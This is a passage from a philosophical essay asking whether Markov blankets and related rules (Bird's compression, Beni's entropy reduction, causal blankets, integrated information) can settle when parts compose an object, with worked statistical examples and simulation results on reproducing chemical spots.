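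Bird generalised this into the rule that things compose an object when they are a "non-divisible maximal collection" and relevant information about the object efficiently compresses the corresponding information about them. He held that whether information is compressed is objective and doesn't depend on anyone's interests.

Beni's first objection is that compression can occur without composition. A map compresses information about the regions of a country, but the regions are not parts of the map. Bird could answer that the relevant information is about location and movement. Beni therefore imagines a model train inside a real train. The two move together, so the model's position indicates the position of the carriages, but the carriages don't compose the model. He also imagines sailors who steer a fleet by the stars of the Little Dipper. The stars give the sailors compressed information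 about the fleet's formation and course, but there is no "shipstar" made of the ships and stars. Bird's requirement of a non-divisible maximal collection is supposed to exclude such cases, but Beni finds no precise account of what it means.

The second objection is about objectivity. Bird takes his idea of a pattern from the philosopher Daniel Dennett, who allowed that two observers might disagree about which parts of the world are pattern and which are noise. The stars, for example, are perhaps informative only for the sailors. Bird tries to narrow the relevant information by tying it to scientific explanation, and conjectures that the objects useful in scientific explanations will be the ones his rule picks out. Beni replies that philosophers still disagree about what makes an explanation simple or unifying. If they did agree, we could define objects by their role in explanations, without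 using compression.

Beni's own rule is that things compose an object when they work together efficiently to reduce their collective entropy, and so keep the whole intact. An animal's cells do this when they jointly keep it in states in which it can survive. Beni considers the rule non-arbitrary because it rests on what living things must do to persist. He restricts it to living things, which brings him close to van Inwagen's view that things compose something only when they form a living system. The rule therefore gives no grounds for counting a hammer as an object. Beni says this restriction gives up some of the generality of Bird's rule in exchange for more objectivity. The rule also applies at several scales, so it can count both a cell and the animal that contains it as objects.

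### When one fungus becomes two

Beni accepts that the objects his rule picks out lack rigid boundaries. He regards this as an advantage because some organisms, such as the underground fungus *Armillaria ostoyae*, have no sharp borders. But the vagueness argument targets restrictions on composition that allow borderline cases, and Beni's rule seems to allow them.

He can partly defend himself with Korman's example of the cat and its loose hair. Even if it is unclear whether a certain thread belongs to the fungus, there is still exactly one fungus.

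The defence fails when the fungus divides. Suppose that two large patches are joined by many threads, which die one at a time. At first the patches work together as a single organism, and at the end they are two independent organisms. To decide whether parts compose a further thing, Beni appeals to efficient collaboration and a "high degree" of functional integration, both of which come in degrees. So at some stage his rule won't settle whether the larger fungus still exists, and the number of things will be vague as well.

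We could sharpen the rule by saying that any joint reduction in entropy is enough, however small. But the water in a puddle loses entropy as it freezes, so only the restriction to living things would exclude puddles, and "living" has borderline cases too, such as viruses. Beni could instead agree with Korman that existence can be vague, and so reject the argument's second premise.

Beni's own remarks suggest another reply to the vagueness argument. He says that his view is compatible with a limited anti-realism about composition, and that we can't step outside our own way of interpreting things to check whether our objectivity is really objective. If so, there may be no observer-independent fact about whether the patches compose one fungus, and the vagueness argument is much weaker against his view. But Beni objected to Bird's account on the grounds that patterns depend on an observer, and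 on this reading Beni's own objects also depend on one.

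## Are Markov blankets found in the world or drawn by the modeller?

Bruineberg and colleagues argue that describing a blanket as something a cell has, like a membrane, mixes up two ideas, and that the mathematics supports only one of them. *Behavioral and Brain Sciences* published their article in 2022 with 35 commentaries, several by Friston and his collaborators.

A boundary rule was supposed to pick out the same boundaries however we describe the system. If Markov blankets change with the description, they reflect how we describe the system and don't settle how many things there are.

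### From a shortcut to a membrane

In his early papers with Markov blankets, from 2007 and 2008, Friston used Pearl blankets to simplify a statistical analysis. The unknown quantities fell into three groups, and the blanket of each group was the other two. Bruineberg and colleagues consider this use correct, if slightly unnecessary.

They trace the change to papers from 2012 and 2013, especially *Life as we know it*. That paper simulates a "primordial soup" of 128 particles that affect one another only at short range. Friston treated the links between the particles as a network, chose eight particles as the inside, and used Pearl's rule to find their blanket. In a picture of the soup, the blanket particles surround those eight much as a membrane would.

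Bruineberg and colleagues don't find this surprising, because in a dense clump of particles with short-range forces, whatever has a link to the inside will sit next to it. They also ask why the list of links covered only electrochemical influences and left out the Newtonian forces in the same simulation. Their main complaint is that Friston found the blanket in the list, then ascribed it to the simulated soup and, by implication, to real living things.

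They compare this to misreading a map. A blue line on a map stands for a river, but a contour line is a device for the reader and doesn't stand for a line on the hillside. Micah Allen and Friston, for example, first wrote that a system's boundary "can be described as" a blanket, then on the next page that the system's existence depends on conserving its boundary, "known technically as a Markov blanket". Other papers state that a blanket "induces" the independence of inside and outside. But a set of variables is a blanket only because that independence holds, so the blanket can't cause it.

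Bruineberg and colleagues therefore distinguish Pearl blankets from Friston blankets, and describe a research project that goes with each. In "inference with a model", a scientist or an animal uses a model to estimate something hidden, and any blankets are part of that model. In "inference within a model", researchers take the network to describe the animal and its surroundings, and the blanket to be where the animal ends. These researchers need a reason to think that the network matches the world in the right way. The mathematics doesn't provide one, because it starts from a given set of variables and their probabilities.

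### The doctor's hammer

Bruineberg and colleagues illustrate the problem with the knee-jerk reflex. A doctor taps a patient's knee with a hammer, which stretches the thigh muscle. A signal runs to motor neurons in the spinal cord, which make the muscle contract, and the leg kicks. The patient can also kick on purpose, by sending a motor command to the same neurons, and somebody else can move the leg by kicking it.

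In their network, the doctor's intention affects the hammer, and the patient's intention affects the motor command. The hammer and the command both affect the spinal neurons. The neurons and the outside kick both affect the leg's movement. Pearl's rule then gives these blankets:

| Chosen as the inside | Parents | Child | Child's other parent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Motor command | patient's intention | spinal neurons | hammer |
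| Spinal neurons | hammer, motor command | leg movement | somebody else's kick |

If we treat the motor command as the internal state, the patient's Markov blanket includes the hammer, even though the doctor is holding it. Choosing the spinal neurons instead doesn't solve this, because the blanket still includes the hammer and now also includes a stranger's kick.

We can't leave the hammer out of the blanket, for the same reason we couldn't leave the sprinkler out of the blanket for rain. If the spinal neurons fired but no hammer struck, the patient probably meant to kick. So knowing whether the hammer struck gives us information about the motor command that we can't get from the neurons alone. We have to either accept a boundary that runs through the doctor's hand or stop using conditional independence to draw it.

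The example is weak as an objection to every possible blanket because its network is so crude. The hammer never touches the spinal cord, but the network leaves out the sensory nerve that runs from the muscle to the spine. If we add that nerve, the blanket of the motor command no longer includes the hammer. It consists of the patient's intention, the spinal neurons and the sensory nerve, all of which are inside the patient.

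Bruineberg and colleagues anticipate this reply and base a stronger argument on it. Adding detail moved the boundary, and more detail would move it again, because there is always a cause closer to the brain than the last one named. They cite the philosopher Michael Anderson, who thinks the boundary would end up at the chemicals at the nearest synapse. Statisticians usually choose the simplest network that predicts their data well, but this doesn't stop the regress, because the choice then depends on the data. For instance, brain scans that record activity in small blocks of tissue can't support a model of single neurons.

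### One house, three sets of readings

The two knee-jerk networks differ in how much they include, but a blanket can also appear or disappear between two descriptions that contain exactly the same information.

Consider again the room, the wall and the street, with temperatures μ, b and η. The room and the street are independent given the wall, so the wall is a blanket. Now suppose that a heating engineer records the room, the wall and the difference between street and room, d = η − μ. This loses nothing, since we can recover the street's temperature by adding d to μ. In the order room, wall, difference, the covariances are:

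(3/4, 1/2, −1/2)
(1/2, 1, 0)
(−1/2, 0, 1)

The precision matrix, where a zero would mean that two variables are independent given the third, is:

(4, −2, 2)
(−2, 2, −1)
(2, −1, 2)

The inverse covariance matrix of the wall temperature, the room temperature and the difference (street minus room) has no zeros, so none of the three variables is a blanket between the other two. Once we know the wall's temperature, the room's temperature and the difference still have a correlation of about −0.71, because a warmer room makes the difference smaller.

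A second engineer records the wall temperature, the difference between the room and street temperatures, and their average. The difference is independent of the other two variables, so the house now seems to consist of two unrelated systems with no need for a blanket between them. The temperatures are the same in all three descriptions.

The blanket changes only when we mix variables together, not when we change units. If we measure the street's temperatures in Fahrenheit, every zero in the precision matrix stays where it was.

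The temperature difference between the room and the street is partly about the room, so one could object that it isn't a proper variable for the outside. But this objection depends on already treating the room and the street as the two things to separate, which is what the blanket was supposed to determine. The difference isn't an artificial quantity either, because the heat a house loses depends on it.

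A modeller who finds no blanket can use the same method to create one by changing the variables. Any three Gaussian variables have three linear combinations with exactly the covariances of our room, wall and street, provided that none of the original variables is fully determined by the other two.

Friston also restricts which variables directly affect which, but a modeller can sometimes still produce a blanket by choosing new variables. Suppose a system is linear, fluctuates around equilibrium without circulating, and receives random disturbances in every direction. Standard linear algebra then lets us rewrite it as a chain, in which each variable directly affects only its neighbours and has its own independent disturbances. So even the full pattern of influences can come from the choice of variables. This result doesn't cover living things, because they circulate through their states.

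### Who chooses the states?

Vicente Raja and four co-authors attacked the free energy principle in *The Markov blanket trick* (2021). They argued, in effect, that a modeller can impose a partition after making the important decisions. In *The emperor has no blanket!*, Raja, Baggs, Chemero and colleagues (2022) give the example of an animal that comes to a gap between two obstacles. We could describe its surroundings by the position of each obstacle, in which case the animal has to infer the gap, or by the width of the gap, in which case it simply detects the gap. We can't use a blanket to choose between these descriptions, because we need the states before we can look for a blanket.

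Whether the gap is wide enough also depends on the animal's body. Psychologists call such a possibility for action an affordance. Raja and colleagues argue that because affordances are relations between an organism and its environment, they cut across any division between inside and outside, as the temperature difference did in the house. They conclude that blankets might just be tools for "modeling a previously decided ontology".

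Friston's own work supports part of this criticism. Bruineberg and colleagues quote a 2021 paper in which he and his co-authors accept that starting from different internal states gives a different partition.

In *There is no "inference within a model"*, Facchin (2022) calls the procedure circular because we have to identify a system's variables before we can find its Pearl blanket. *Enough blanket metaphysics, time for data-driven heuristics* (Rorot, Korbak, Litwin and colleagues, 2022) makes a similar point about Friston blankets. Finding one exactly would require the equations for how the whole system behaves, and it is unclear what the blanket would add once we had them. Rorot and colleagues prefer the approximate methods common in machine learning, which can suggest where a boundary might be but can be wrong.

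Bruineberg and colleagues argue that using the free energy principle to select blankets, by keeping only those around systems that minimise free energy, would leave far too many. Researchers have already modelled the Earth's climate, enzyme reactions and the Watt governor, a device that regulates the speed of a steam engine, as minimising free energy.

### One mathematical object

Friston's collaborator Maxwell Ramstead denies that there are two kinds of blanket. In *The empire strikes back*, Ramstead (2022) argues that Pearl and Friston blankets are both just Markov blankets, one in static statistics and the other in systems that change over time. He compares them to the number 1, which is the same number among the whole numbers, where nothing lies between 1 and 2, as among the real numbers, where infinitely many numbers do. Friston (2022) agrees in *Maps and territories, smoke, and mirrors*.

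Parr (2022), in *What's special about space?*, describes three beads in a row with a spring between each pair of neighbours. The energy stored in the springs determines how probable each arrangement is. The outer beads are independent given the position of the middle one, so the middle bead is a Markov blanket between them. It is also a spatial boundary, because the springs push back when two beads come close, which makes it very unlikely that one will pass another. Parr concludes that a spatial boundary requires a special kind of model, but not a special kind of Markov blanket.

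Parr's example is the best reply to the charge that Friston blankets are a separate invention, because the independence in it comes from the springs and would hold even if nobody had ever drawn a network. Numerical tests are needed to determine whether it also holds in systems full of feedback.

However, the reply doesn't remove the dependence on variables. Parr writes that a blanket must always be defined in relation to a model, by which he means a joint probability distribution. We could describe his beads by the lengths of the springs instead of their positions, and then the middle bead would no longer be one of the variables. Friston accepts that no blanket is privileged but denies that this makes blankets arbitrary, because there are many ways of "carving nature at its joints". He may well be right, but the modeller still has to decide how many systems to divide nature into.

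The defenders also disagree about how to interpret their models. In 2019 Ramstead, Friston and two co-authors called their claims about the boundaries of cognitive systems "ontological". In his commentary, Ramstead describes the same project as building scientific models of boundaries "in an instrumentalist fashion", treating them as useful fictions. Friston still holds that blankets model the real boundaries of living systems, whichever view one takes of the models.

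### Real but idealised

Kiverstein and Kirchhoff (2022) defend a moderate realism in *Scientific realism about Friston blankets without literalism*. They neither treat blankets as fictions nor believe that the world is literally a network. A physicist can model a planet as a single point without thinking it is one, and the model still describes a real orbit. In their view, a blanket can likewise give an idealised description of the real processes by which an organism produces and maintains its boundary. They accuse Bruineberg and colleagues of a "literalist fallacy", the assumption that a blanket can represent a real boundary only if the organism literally has a blanket.

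Kiefer and Hohwy (2022) discuss the map comparison in *Bayesian realism and structural representation*. A hiker who sees crowded contour lines expects a steep slope and finds one, so the lines do represent the terrain, though more abstractly than a blue line represents a river. Similarly, a theory can be right about the world if the relations among its variables match relations among real things. If scientists with different interests pick out different sets of dependencies, all of them can be real.

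I find no fault in the hiker's reasoning, but contour lines are a poor model for boundaries between things.

The height of a hillside is real, but a mapmaker draws a line at 100 metres because it is a round number, and the line doesn't divide the hill into two objects. If Markov blankets are like that line, this isn't a problem for Kiefer and Hohwy. They find the free energy principle interesting for its account of how systems maintain their boundaries, and "not as a tool for distinguishing organisms from their environments", which they think we can do well enough without it. That is a reasonable view of the principle, but it gives up on using blankets to answer the composition question.

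Idealisation is a problem here too, because the main advantage of the blanket rule was its cut-off at exactly zero leakage between inside and outside. If a model with no leakage is only approximately true of a cell, the cell may lack the model's sharp boundary.

Kiverstein and Kirchhoff also accept that the scientist chooses where to put the blanket in a model. They argue that the choice isn't arbitrary, because the scientist's explanatory interests guide it. But two scientists with different interests could then draw different boundaries without either making a mistake.

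In *A continuity of Markov blanket interpretations under the free-energy principle*, Seth, Korbak and Tschantz (2022) object to the sharp contrast between blankets as modelling tools and blankets as real boundaries. A researcher can start with a blanket as a convenient tool, then add to the model the processes by which a cell produces its own membrane, or how an animal's body interacts with its surroundings. As the model makes more specific causal claims, it gradually becomes more reasonable to read it as a description of the system. On this view, the additions are part of the explanation, and the blanket is still useful because it specifies the parts of the model that concern boundaries.

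This seems to describe correctly how confidence in a model grows. It would also support realism about a particular boundary if the blanket stayed in roughly the same place as the model improved. But in the knee-jerk example the blanket moved from the hammer to a nerve, and Anderson's regress suggests it might keep moving.

### Nothing but models

A more radical reply is that every science has this problem. Beck (2022) writes in *Markov blankets and Bayesian territories* that "all we have are models", and he would avoid the word "reality" altogether. He thinks that if anything deserves to be called the territory, it is our observations. When we find a blanket in those, we can predict what happens outside it without knowing what is inside, as long as we keep observing the blanket. For Beck, this is what makes something an object, and it is why we can usually ignore what protons are made of.

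Sánchez-Cañizares (2022) adds in *Markov blankets as boundary conditions* that physics in general has to assume a division between system and environment before it can calculate anything. Someone who dismisses blankets because the modeller has to assume them might have to dismiss systems of every kind.

These are good reasons not to hold blankets to a higher standard than the rest of science. But only some results stay the same when we change the description. Whether we use Celsius or Fahrenheit, we agree about which of two rooms is warmer. The engineers in the example agreed about every temperature but still disagreed about whether there was a blanket. Basing objects on observations doesn't help, since the engineers could all have made the same observations.

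Hipólito and van Es (2022) accept this dependence and see no harm in it. Their example in *Free-energy pragmatics* is a baseball player catching a ball. To explain the catch, we study the player, the ball and the field. To explain how he plays the game, we also need the other players and the score, and the boundary changes again if we are interested in his weekly leisure. They think asking for an objective boundary as well adds nothing to the research. That may be so in psychology, but an answer to the composition question has to supply such a boundary.

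Bruineberg and colleagues titled their reply to the commentaries *The Emperor Is Naked*, echoing Raja and colleagues, who had complained that the original article was too conciliatory and declared that "the emperor is indeed naked". In a note to the original article, Bruineberg and colleagues answer the charge of literalism by saying that they accuse nobody of believing that the world is made of nodes and arrows. They are criticising the weaker assumption that a blanket in a model corresponds, in a non-arbitrary way, to a meaningful boundary in the world. Moderate realists make that assumption too, so they still need to argue for it.

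### Three meanings of "artifact"

Once we have chosen to describe a house by the temperatures of the room, the wall and the street, it is a fact about the house that the room and street temperatures are independent given the wall temperature. Anyone could check this with three thermometers and enough readings. So the arguments above don't show that blankets are an artifact of modelling in the sense that they don't exist. If blankets didn't exist, a composition rule based on them would have nothing to work with.

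"Artifact" might instead mean that blankets exist but don't mark the boundary of a mind, and there is good evidence for this. Menary and Gillett (2022) point out in *Markov blankets do not demarcate the boundaries of the mind* that a blanket is compatible with both Hohwy's view that the mind is inside the skull and Clark's view that it extends into the world, so finding one doesn't show which view is right. Facchin adds that if "internal" just means "inside the blanket", the view that the mind is internal becomes true by definition. These arguments wouldn't defeat a rule about objects, since a cup's blanket could mark where the cup ends even if no blanket marks where a mind does.

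The claim that blankets exist only relative to a choice of variables is the damaging one, because how many things there are shouldn't depend on which quantities an engineer writes down. It is also the one the house example supports, and many of the defenders accept some version of it.

We could try to avoid choosing a description by saying that things compose something if they have a blanket in at least one description, but blankets are so easy to construct that this comes close to universalism. If we require a blanket in every description, one awkward set of variables is enough to rule out an object, which brings us close to nihilism. Anything in between needs a list of permitted descriptions, and that list would largely determine what exists.

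The best candidate for a list of allowed variables comes from physics. We could allow only the position and velocity of each particle. Nave (2022) explains in *Boundaries and borders gone! But life goes on* why this gives the wrong objects. Friston has argued that a candle flame can't have a blanket because its particles are in constant flux, but a cell's membrane is in flux too. The slime mould *Dictyostelium* replaces its entire membrane in roughly four to ten minutes, so a blanket made of particular molecules would be gone long before the cell was.

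We could avoid the problem of molecular turnover by using a variable such as "the state of the membrane", which can last as long as the cell does, whichever molecules make it up. But Nave points out that we then have to identify the cell's organisation through that turnover before we can test for any independence. Integrated information theory also needs a choice of units, but its proposed rule is to choose the ones that maximise integrated information. The free energy principle has no comparable rule, so we have to know which molecules belong to the cell before looking for its blanket.

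## Do blankets hold exactly in systems that have been tested?

Even after we have settled on the variables, a system that changes over time can lack a blanket although nothing inside it directly affects anything outside it. Checking for direct effects was enough in the room and street example, because there was a blanket exactly when no crack linked the room to the street.

### Why removing direct links is not enough

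Two rooms might share a thick wall with a heating pipe in it. The wall warms both rooms, the rooms don't affect the wall, and no heat passes directly between the rooms. The pipe was hot an hour ago, and both rooms are still warm from it. The wall has since cooled, so its present temperature doesn't indicate that the pipe was hot. One room's temperature therefore helps predict the other's, even when the wall's present temperature is known.

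Suppose each temperature drifts back towards its average at the same rate, the wall pulls on each room half as strongly as this, and all three temperatures receive independent random disturbances of equal size. The two rooms then have a correlation of 1/9, which falls only to 1/17 once we know the wall's present temperature. If the rooms also pull on the wall as strongly as it pulls on them, we get the matrix from the earlier example, where the correlation is 1/3 and falls to exactly zero given the wall's temperature. So the earlier blanket depended on the wall and rooms influencing each other equally, as well as on the rooms having no direct link.

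Organisms rarely have this balance. Their surroundings affect them through the senses, and they affect their surroundings in turn through action. Earlier events leave traces on both sides that the surface no longer shows. Memory is the clearest case. Rosas, Mediano and colleagues (2020) point out in *Causal blankets* that if a blanket screens off the outside at each moment, the inside can't carry more information about the outside than it does about the blanket. But a woman lying in bed with her eyes shut knows where she parked her car, though nothing in her present sensations or movements indicates where it is, so her skin and sense organs don't meet the strict condition for a blanket.

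### The mathematical critiques

Biehl, Pollock and Kanai (2020), in *A Technical Critique of Some Parts of the Free Energy Principle*, dispute the assumption that Friston's pattern of permitted influences amounts to conditional independence. They found Markov blankets defined in both ways in the literature and proved that neither definition implies the other.

One of their counterexamples has one external, one sensory, one active and one internal variable. The internal and external variables never affect each other directly, and all the permitted influences have the same strength. Yet the internal and external variables still have a correlation of about 0.15 given the exact state of the blanket. Changing the strengths can bring this correlation to zero, but if all but one are held fixed, only a few isolated values of the last one will produce zero. Biehl and colleagues also constructed a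 converse example, in which the internal and external variables affect each other directly but are independent given the blanket. The strength of the direct link has to be a particular solution of a fifth-degree equation, about −0.08.

In *How particular is the physics of the free energy principle?*, Aguilera, Millidge and colleagues (2021) ask how common blankets are among systems with the right pattern of influences. They challenge the assumption that blankets arise naturally wherever senses and actions mediate between an organism and its surroundings. They studied linear systems with weak links, whose statistics can be written as a series in link strength. The blanket holds to first order, but at second order a dependence between the two sides appears whenever one blanket variable affects both. Its size is a quarter of the product of the two link strengths. For the rooms this gives 1/2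 × 1/2 × 1/4 = 1/16, close to the exact value of 1/17.

The blanket can still hold if the terms happen to cancel, or if all influences run one way round a circle, though in the second case it generally fails again once the links are stronger. Perfectly symmetrical influences also preserve the blanket. Aguilera and colleagues think such symmetry is highly unusual in living things, which take in matter and energy from their surroundings and act on those surroundings in quite different ways. They also object that the free energy principle confuses the average rate of change with the rate at which an average changes. That objection concerns the claim about inference, so a boundary rule could be right even if the objection is correct.

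*Knitting a Markov blanket is hard when you are out-of-equilibrium* tested two nonlinear systems. The first was a pair of linked Lorenz systems, each a set of three equations with chaotic solutions. Earlier work by Friston and others had found a blanket there after approximating the statistics with a bell curve. In ten million simulated runs without that approximation, *Knitting a Markov blanket* found a clear dependence between inside and outside given the blanket. The second was a network of six two-valued units, small enough that its probabilities could be calculated exactly. With symmetrical links, the network reached equilibrium and the blanket was exact. Across 10,000 sets of random asymmetrical links, the dependence tended to grow with distance from equilibrium, and living things are far from equilibrium.

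### Are small systems misleading?

In *Some interesting observations on the free energy principle*, Friston, Da Costa and Parr (2020) accept that neither condition implies the other. They reply that the principle applies only to systems that meet both, and admit that early versions did not make this explicit. They then describe a form of motion that guarantees both, in which the circulating part does not link the internal and active states to the sensory and external ones.

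This repairs the theorem, but it also changes how the definition answers the composition question. If a thing is whatever has an exact blanket, and an exact blanket requires more than a surface that mediates all influence, then it is an open question whether cells and animals are things.

A second reply is that the critics' systems are too small. *On Bayesian mechanics* compares their linear systems to damped springs with one degree of freedom each, and says blankets are rare in small systems but ubiquitous in large ones (a teaspoon of water contains about 10²³ molecules).

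The argument for this comes from Heins and Da Costa (2022), in *Sparse coupling and Markov blankets*. For systems with bell-curve statistics and Friston's form of motion, they show that the inside and outside are independent given the blanket exactly when

Q_ηs H_sμ = 0

Here Q_ηs describes how the circulating motion links the external variables to the sensory ones, and H_sμ contains the entries of the precision matrix for the sensory and internal variables. If both matrices are mostly zeros, a nonzero entry in one will rarely be multiplied by a nonzero entry in the other. The probability that the product of two such matrices is zero approaches 1 as the number of variables grows.

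Heins and Da Costa say that this depends on whether links in real systems are local, and leave that for future work to check. There are two further reasons for doubt. First, a zero in the precision matrix means that two variables are independent given all the others, so assuming many zeros means assuming much of the independence that the argument is meant to establish. Second, sensory variables lie on the surface rather than at random positions. The neighbours of the inside meet the neighbours of the outside there, so nonzero entries should line up. A blanket several layers thick would avoid the second problem, because the layer next to the outside would no longer be next to the inside.

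### Chemical spots that reproduce

In October 2026, Pearson tested whether any of this matters for something that looks like an organism. The test used the Gray–Scott model, a simulation of two chemicals that react and diffuse across a surface. The substrate flows in everywhere at a steady rate, while the activator turns substrate into more activator and decays. At suitable rates, the activator gathers into spots that grow, stretch and divide. Crowded spots compete for substrate, and some die.

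To look for a spot's blanket, Pearson first had to decide where each spot was. The procedure had four steps:

1. Separate spot from background with an automatically chosen cutoff in the activator's concentration.
2. Mark each local peak, with peaks at least 24 pixels apart. (A typical spot has a radius of about 21 pixels.)
3. Treat the concentrations as an upside-down landscape, fill every basin from its marker at the same rate, and draw a boundary where water from two basins meets.
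4. Merge touching regions that overlap too much to be separate spots.

The inside was the average activator concentration in the spot's core, and the outside was the average in a ring 24 pixels wide just beyond the spot's boundary. For the blanket, Pearson used the flux, the net amount of each chemical diffusing across the boundary. The main run gave 96,315 observations of spots in 500 snapshots.

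The spots did have some of the features Friston expects. They moved only about 3% of their radius in the time the background chemistry takes to settle. Substrate always flowed in and activator always flowed out, although that nearly follows from defining a spot as a place with a lot of activator and little substrate.

Flux only partly screened off the inside from the outside. In the main run, the correlation between inside and outside was −0.240, and −0.190 after allowing for flux. Across this run and 2,500 shorter ones, allowing for flux removed about 38–40% of the linear dependence, measured as shared variance. Pearson then estimated the mutual information between inside and outside, which also detects nonlinear dependence and is measured in nats when the logarithms are natural.

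| What we already know | Remaining dependence (nats) | Change |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.075 | |
| Flux of both chemicals | 0.130 | up 73% |
| Concentrations at the boundary | 0.061 | down 19% |

Knowing the flux nearly doubled the dependence, whereas a blanket would have brought it to zero. Knowing the flux also raised the dependence, from 0.086 to 0.148 nats, when Pearson picked out the spots with a fixed cutoff and no basins. Crowding and differences in size didn't explain the pattern, and neither did differences between individual spots, because the correlation persisted when Pearson compared each spot only with itself at other times.

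### Why flux increased the dependence

Flux is a collider, a variable that two others affect. The wet pavement was one too, which is why knowing about it made rain and the sprinkler informative about each other.

Diffusion across a boundary depends on the difference in concentration between the two sides. Suppose we know only that the inside is 3 units more concentrated than the outside. If we then learn that the inside is at 7, the outside must be at 4. Fixing the flux therefore makes the two concentrations dependent, even if they were independent before. The linear test missed this partly because it combined the two fluxes into one number, while the nonlinear test used both.

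Concentration at the boundary is a better candidate for the blanket because it is a state of the boundary itself rather than a joint effect of the two sides. Yet conditioning on it removed only about a fifth of the dependence between them.

Pearson cautions that these tests use coarse summaries of the inside and outside, so a failure to screen one average from another doesn't by itself show that no division of the full system would work. This caveat is limited because averaging can only lose information. If two averages are dependent given the flux, the full inside and outside are at least as dependent given the same flux. A richer description of the boundary might still screen better than two numbers do. Pearson also tested single moments, while a blanket may be more naturally defined over histories. The simulated chemistry has no random disturbances, which Friston's construction assumes.

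### A blanket as thick as the spot

A thicker blanket worked much better. Pearson took a band of the surrounding chemicals, summarised it by three averages of each chemical, and measured the dependence between the spot's core and the ring just beyond the band. As a control, he repeated this for disks of the same size where there was no spot.

| Remaining dependence (nats) | No band, flux only | 8-pixel band | 16-pixel band | 24-pixel band | 40-pixel band |
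|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spots | 0.173 | 0.092 | 0.032 | 0.000 | 0.004 |
| Empty disks | 0.217 | 0.018 | −0.008 | −0.006 | −0.006 |

(The flux-only figure for spots differs from the earlier 0.130 because Pearson measured the outside slightly differently here. Values below zero are noise in the estimates.)

A band about one radius thick screens a spot to within 0.005 nats, which supports the defenders' view that locally linked systems should have blankets of some thickness. But the empty disks also have blankets, and theirs are thinner. The screening comes from short-range chemical diffusion, which would give almost any patch of the surface a blanket, so a rule that accepts every patch with one would reject almost nothing.

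The thick band may not be an exact blanket either. The averages inside and outside it are nearly independent, but averages can hide dependence between the full inside and outside. Even for the averages, no finite set of noisy measurements can distinguish zero dependence from a dependence of 0.0001 nats. The positive result therefore has to be stated with a tolerance, which the thin boundary's failure doesn't require.

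### Weak blankets

It may be a mistake to require an exact blanket. *Weak Markov Blankets in High-Dimensional, Sparsely-Coupled Random Dynamical Systems* (Sakthivadivel, 2022) develops a weaker version for large systems. According to *On Bayesian mechanics*, the proof uses a "blanket index", which measures how far a system is from having a strict blanket. The probability that this index is zero tends to 1 as the number of variables grows.

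That result is useful for applying Friston's mathematics to a brain. It is incomplete as a rule for counting things, because every actual system is finite, and a probability close to 1 doesn't establish whether a particular system has a blanket. We could accept a small index instead of requiring zero, but then we would have to say how small. Another problem is that if nearly all large systems with local links have weak blankets, the rule will accept nearly all of them.

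### Causal blankets

Rosas and colleagues change the condition to one about how each side's past predicts the other's next step. Their method starts with any split of the world into two parts, such as a person and her surroundings. Two of the person's possible pasts belong to the same group if they give the same prediction of what the surroundings will do next, given the surroundings' own past. The group containing her actual past is the "active" variable. Grouping the surroundings' possible pasts in the same way, by how they predict the person's next step, gives the "sensory" variable. The two variables together are the causal blanket.

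Causal blankets can account for the memory of the parked car, which can stay in the woman's head without affecting her surroundings until she acts on it. They require neither a steady state nor a particular kind of randomness. They also need no tolerance, because Rosas and colleagues prove that every split has exactly one causal blanket.

For the composition question, though, this leads back to universalism, because even your left shoe plus the Moon has a causal blanket separating it from everything else. Rosas and colleagues therefore measure how well a description in terms of perception and action fits each split between a system and everything else. The causal blanket accounts for the dependence that runs from the past of one side to the next step of the other. The rest of the dependence is a tendency for the two sides to change together in ways that their pasts don't explain. Rosas and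 colleagues call this part synergistic, and the more of it there is, the worse the description fits.

Counting only splits with no such leftover would be an exact rule, but it would depend on the time step. Two people who exchange messages every second seem to change together if we observe them once a minute, and Rosas and colleagues note that sampling too rarely can produce this kind of false synchrony. If we allow some leftover instead, we need a limit on it.

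### Blankets that move

In *Dynamic Markov Blanket Detection for Macroscopic Physics Discovery*, Beck and Ramstead look for boundaries in data with an algorithm that labels each small element of a system, at each moment, as inside an object, on its boundary or in the environment. The labels can change, so an object can travel or exchange matter with its surroundings. For a flame burning along a fuse, the boundary is the moving point between the burned and unburned parts. They report that the algorithm also correctly labelled the parts of Newton's cradle and a simulated cell.

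Beck and Ramstead apply the blanket condition to whole histories. They agree with the critics that systems with the right pattern of influences do not generally have blankets at a single moment. But they write that this historical definition is "too expansive to be of practical use", because every microscopic element has a blanket at every instant, and letting blankets move adds many more.

They solve this with Occam's razor, preferring the division that gives the simplest description of how the whole system behaves. This is the most promising of the rescues, because choosing the best score requires no cutoff. However, the algorithm assumes that the large-scale behaviour has a blanket and then finds the one that fits best, so a successful fit doesn't show that the blanket is exact. The labels are also probabilities. An element might have a 51% chance of being on the boundary, and the modeller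 must either take the most likely label or choose a cutoff. Taking the most likely label leaves no borderline cases, but the resulting boundary depends on what the modeller measured, how many objects the model allows and which descriptions count as simple, so two competent modellers may find different boundaries.

### How small a leak is small enough?

Most of these rescues need a tolerance to accept real systems without accepting nearly everything. In Pearson's figures, 0.061 nats of dependence remained once the concentrations at the boundary were known. The thin boundary is therefore a blanket, and the spot counts as a thing, with a tolerance of 0.07 nats but not with one of 0.05. For the bands in the second table, a tolerance of 0.05 gives the spot a blanket 16 pixels thick, and a tolerance of 0.01 gives it one of 24. The chemistry gives no reason to prefer any of these tolerances. A tolerance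 of 0.08 would be met even with no blanket, since the dependence was only 0.075 nats to begin with.

The alternative is to require only that the leak be "small", without setting an exact limit. That brings back borderline cases, and therefore the vagueness argument. When a spot divides, its neck narrows gradually, and the dependence between the two halves presumably falls gradually too, so at some moments it will be indeterminate whether there is one spot or two. Pearson had to deal with this in practice, because a spot can pinch into a peanut shape and then recover. He counted a division only if both offspring lasted more than 50 units of time. That is a sensible rule for counting, but separating for 51 units rather than 49 hardly makes a spot a different kind of thing.

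If we counted a leak as zero whenever we couldn't detect it, the limit would depend on how much data we had. Pearson remarks that with so many observations, a test would almost certainly reject exact independence. Under this rule, the same spot could count as a thing after a hundred observations but not after a hundred thousand.

Choosing whichever boundary leaks least would avoid the need for a limit, but it would tend to push the boundary outwards, because a wider band usually leaks less. If the system is the whole universe, there is nothing outside for it to depend on, so the leak is exactly zero. A comparison can pick out a boundary only if the quantity we compare doesn't keep improving as we include more of the world.

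## How does integrated information theory pick one boundary?

Integrated information theory ranks candidate systems by their integrated information. A system's score is limited by the weakest connection between its parts, so adding a loosely connected unit tends to lower the score. The highest score can therefore belong to a medium-sized system, such as part of a brain, rather than to the whole universe.

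### From experience to a physical system

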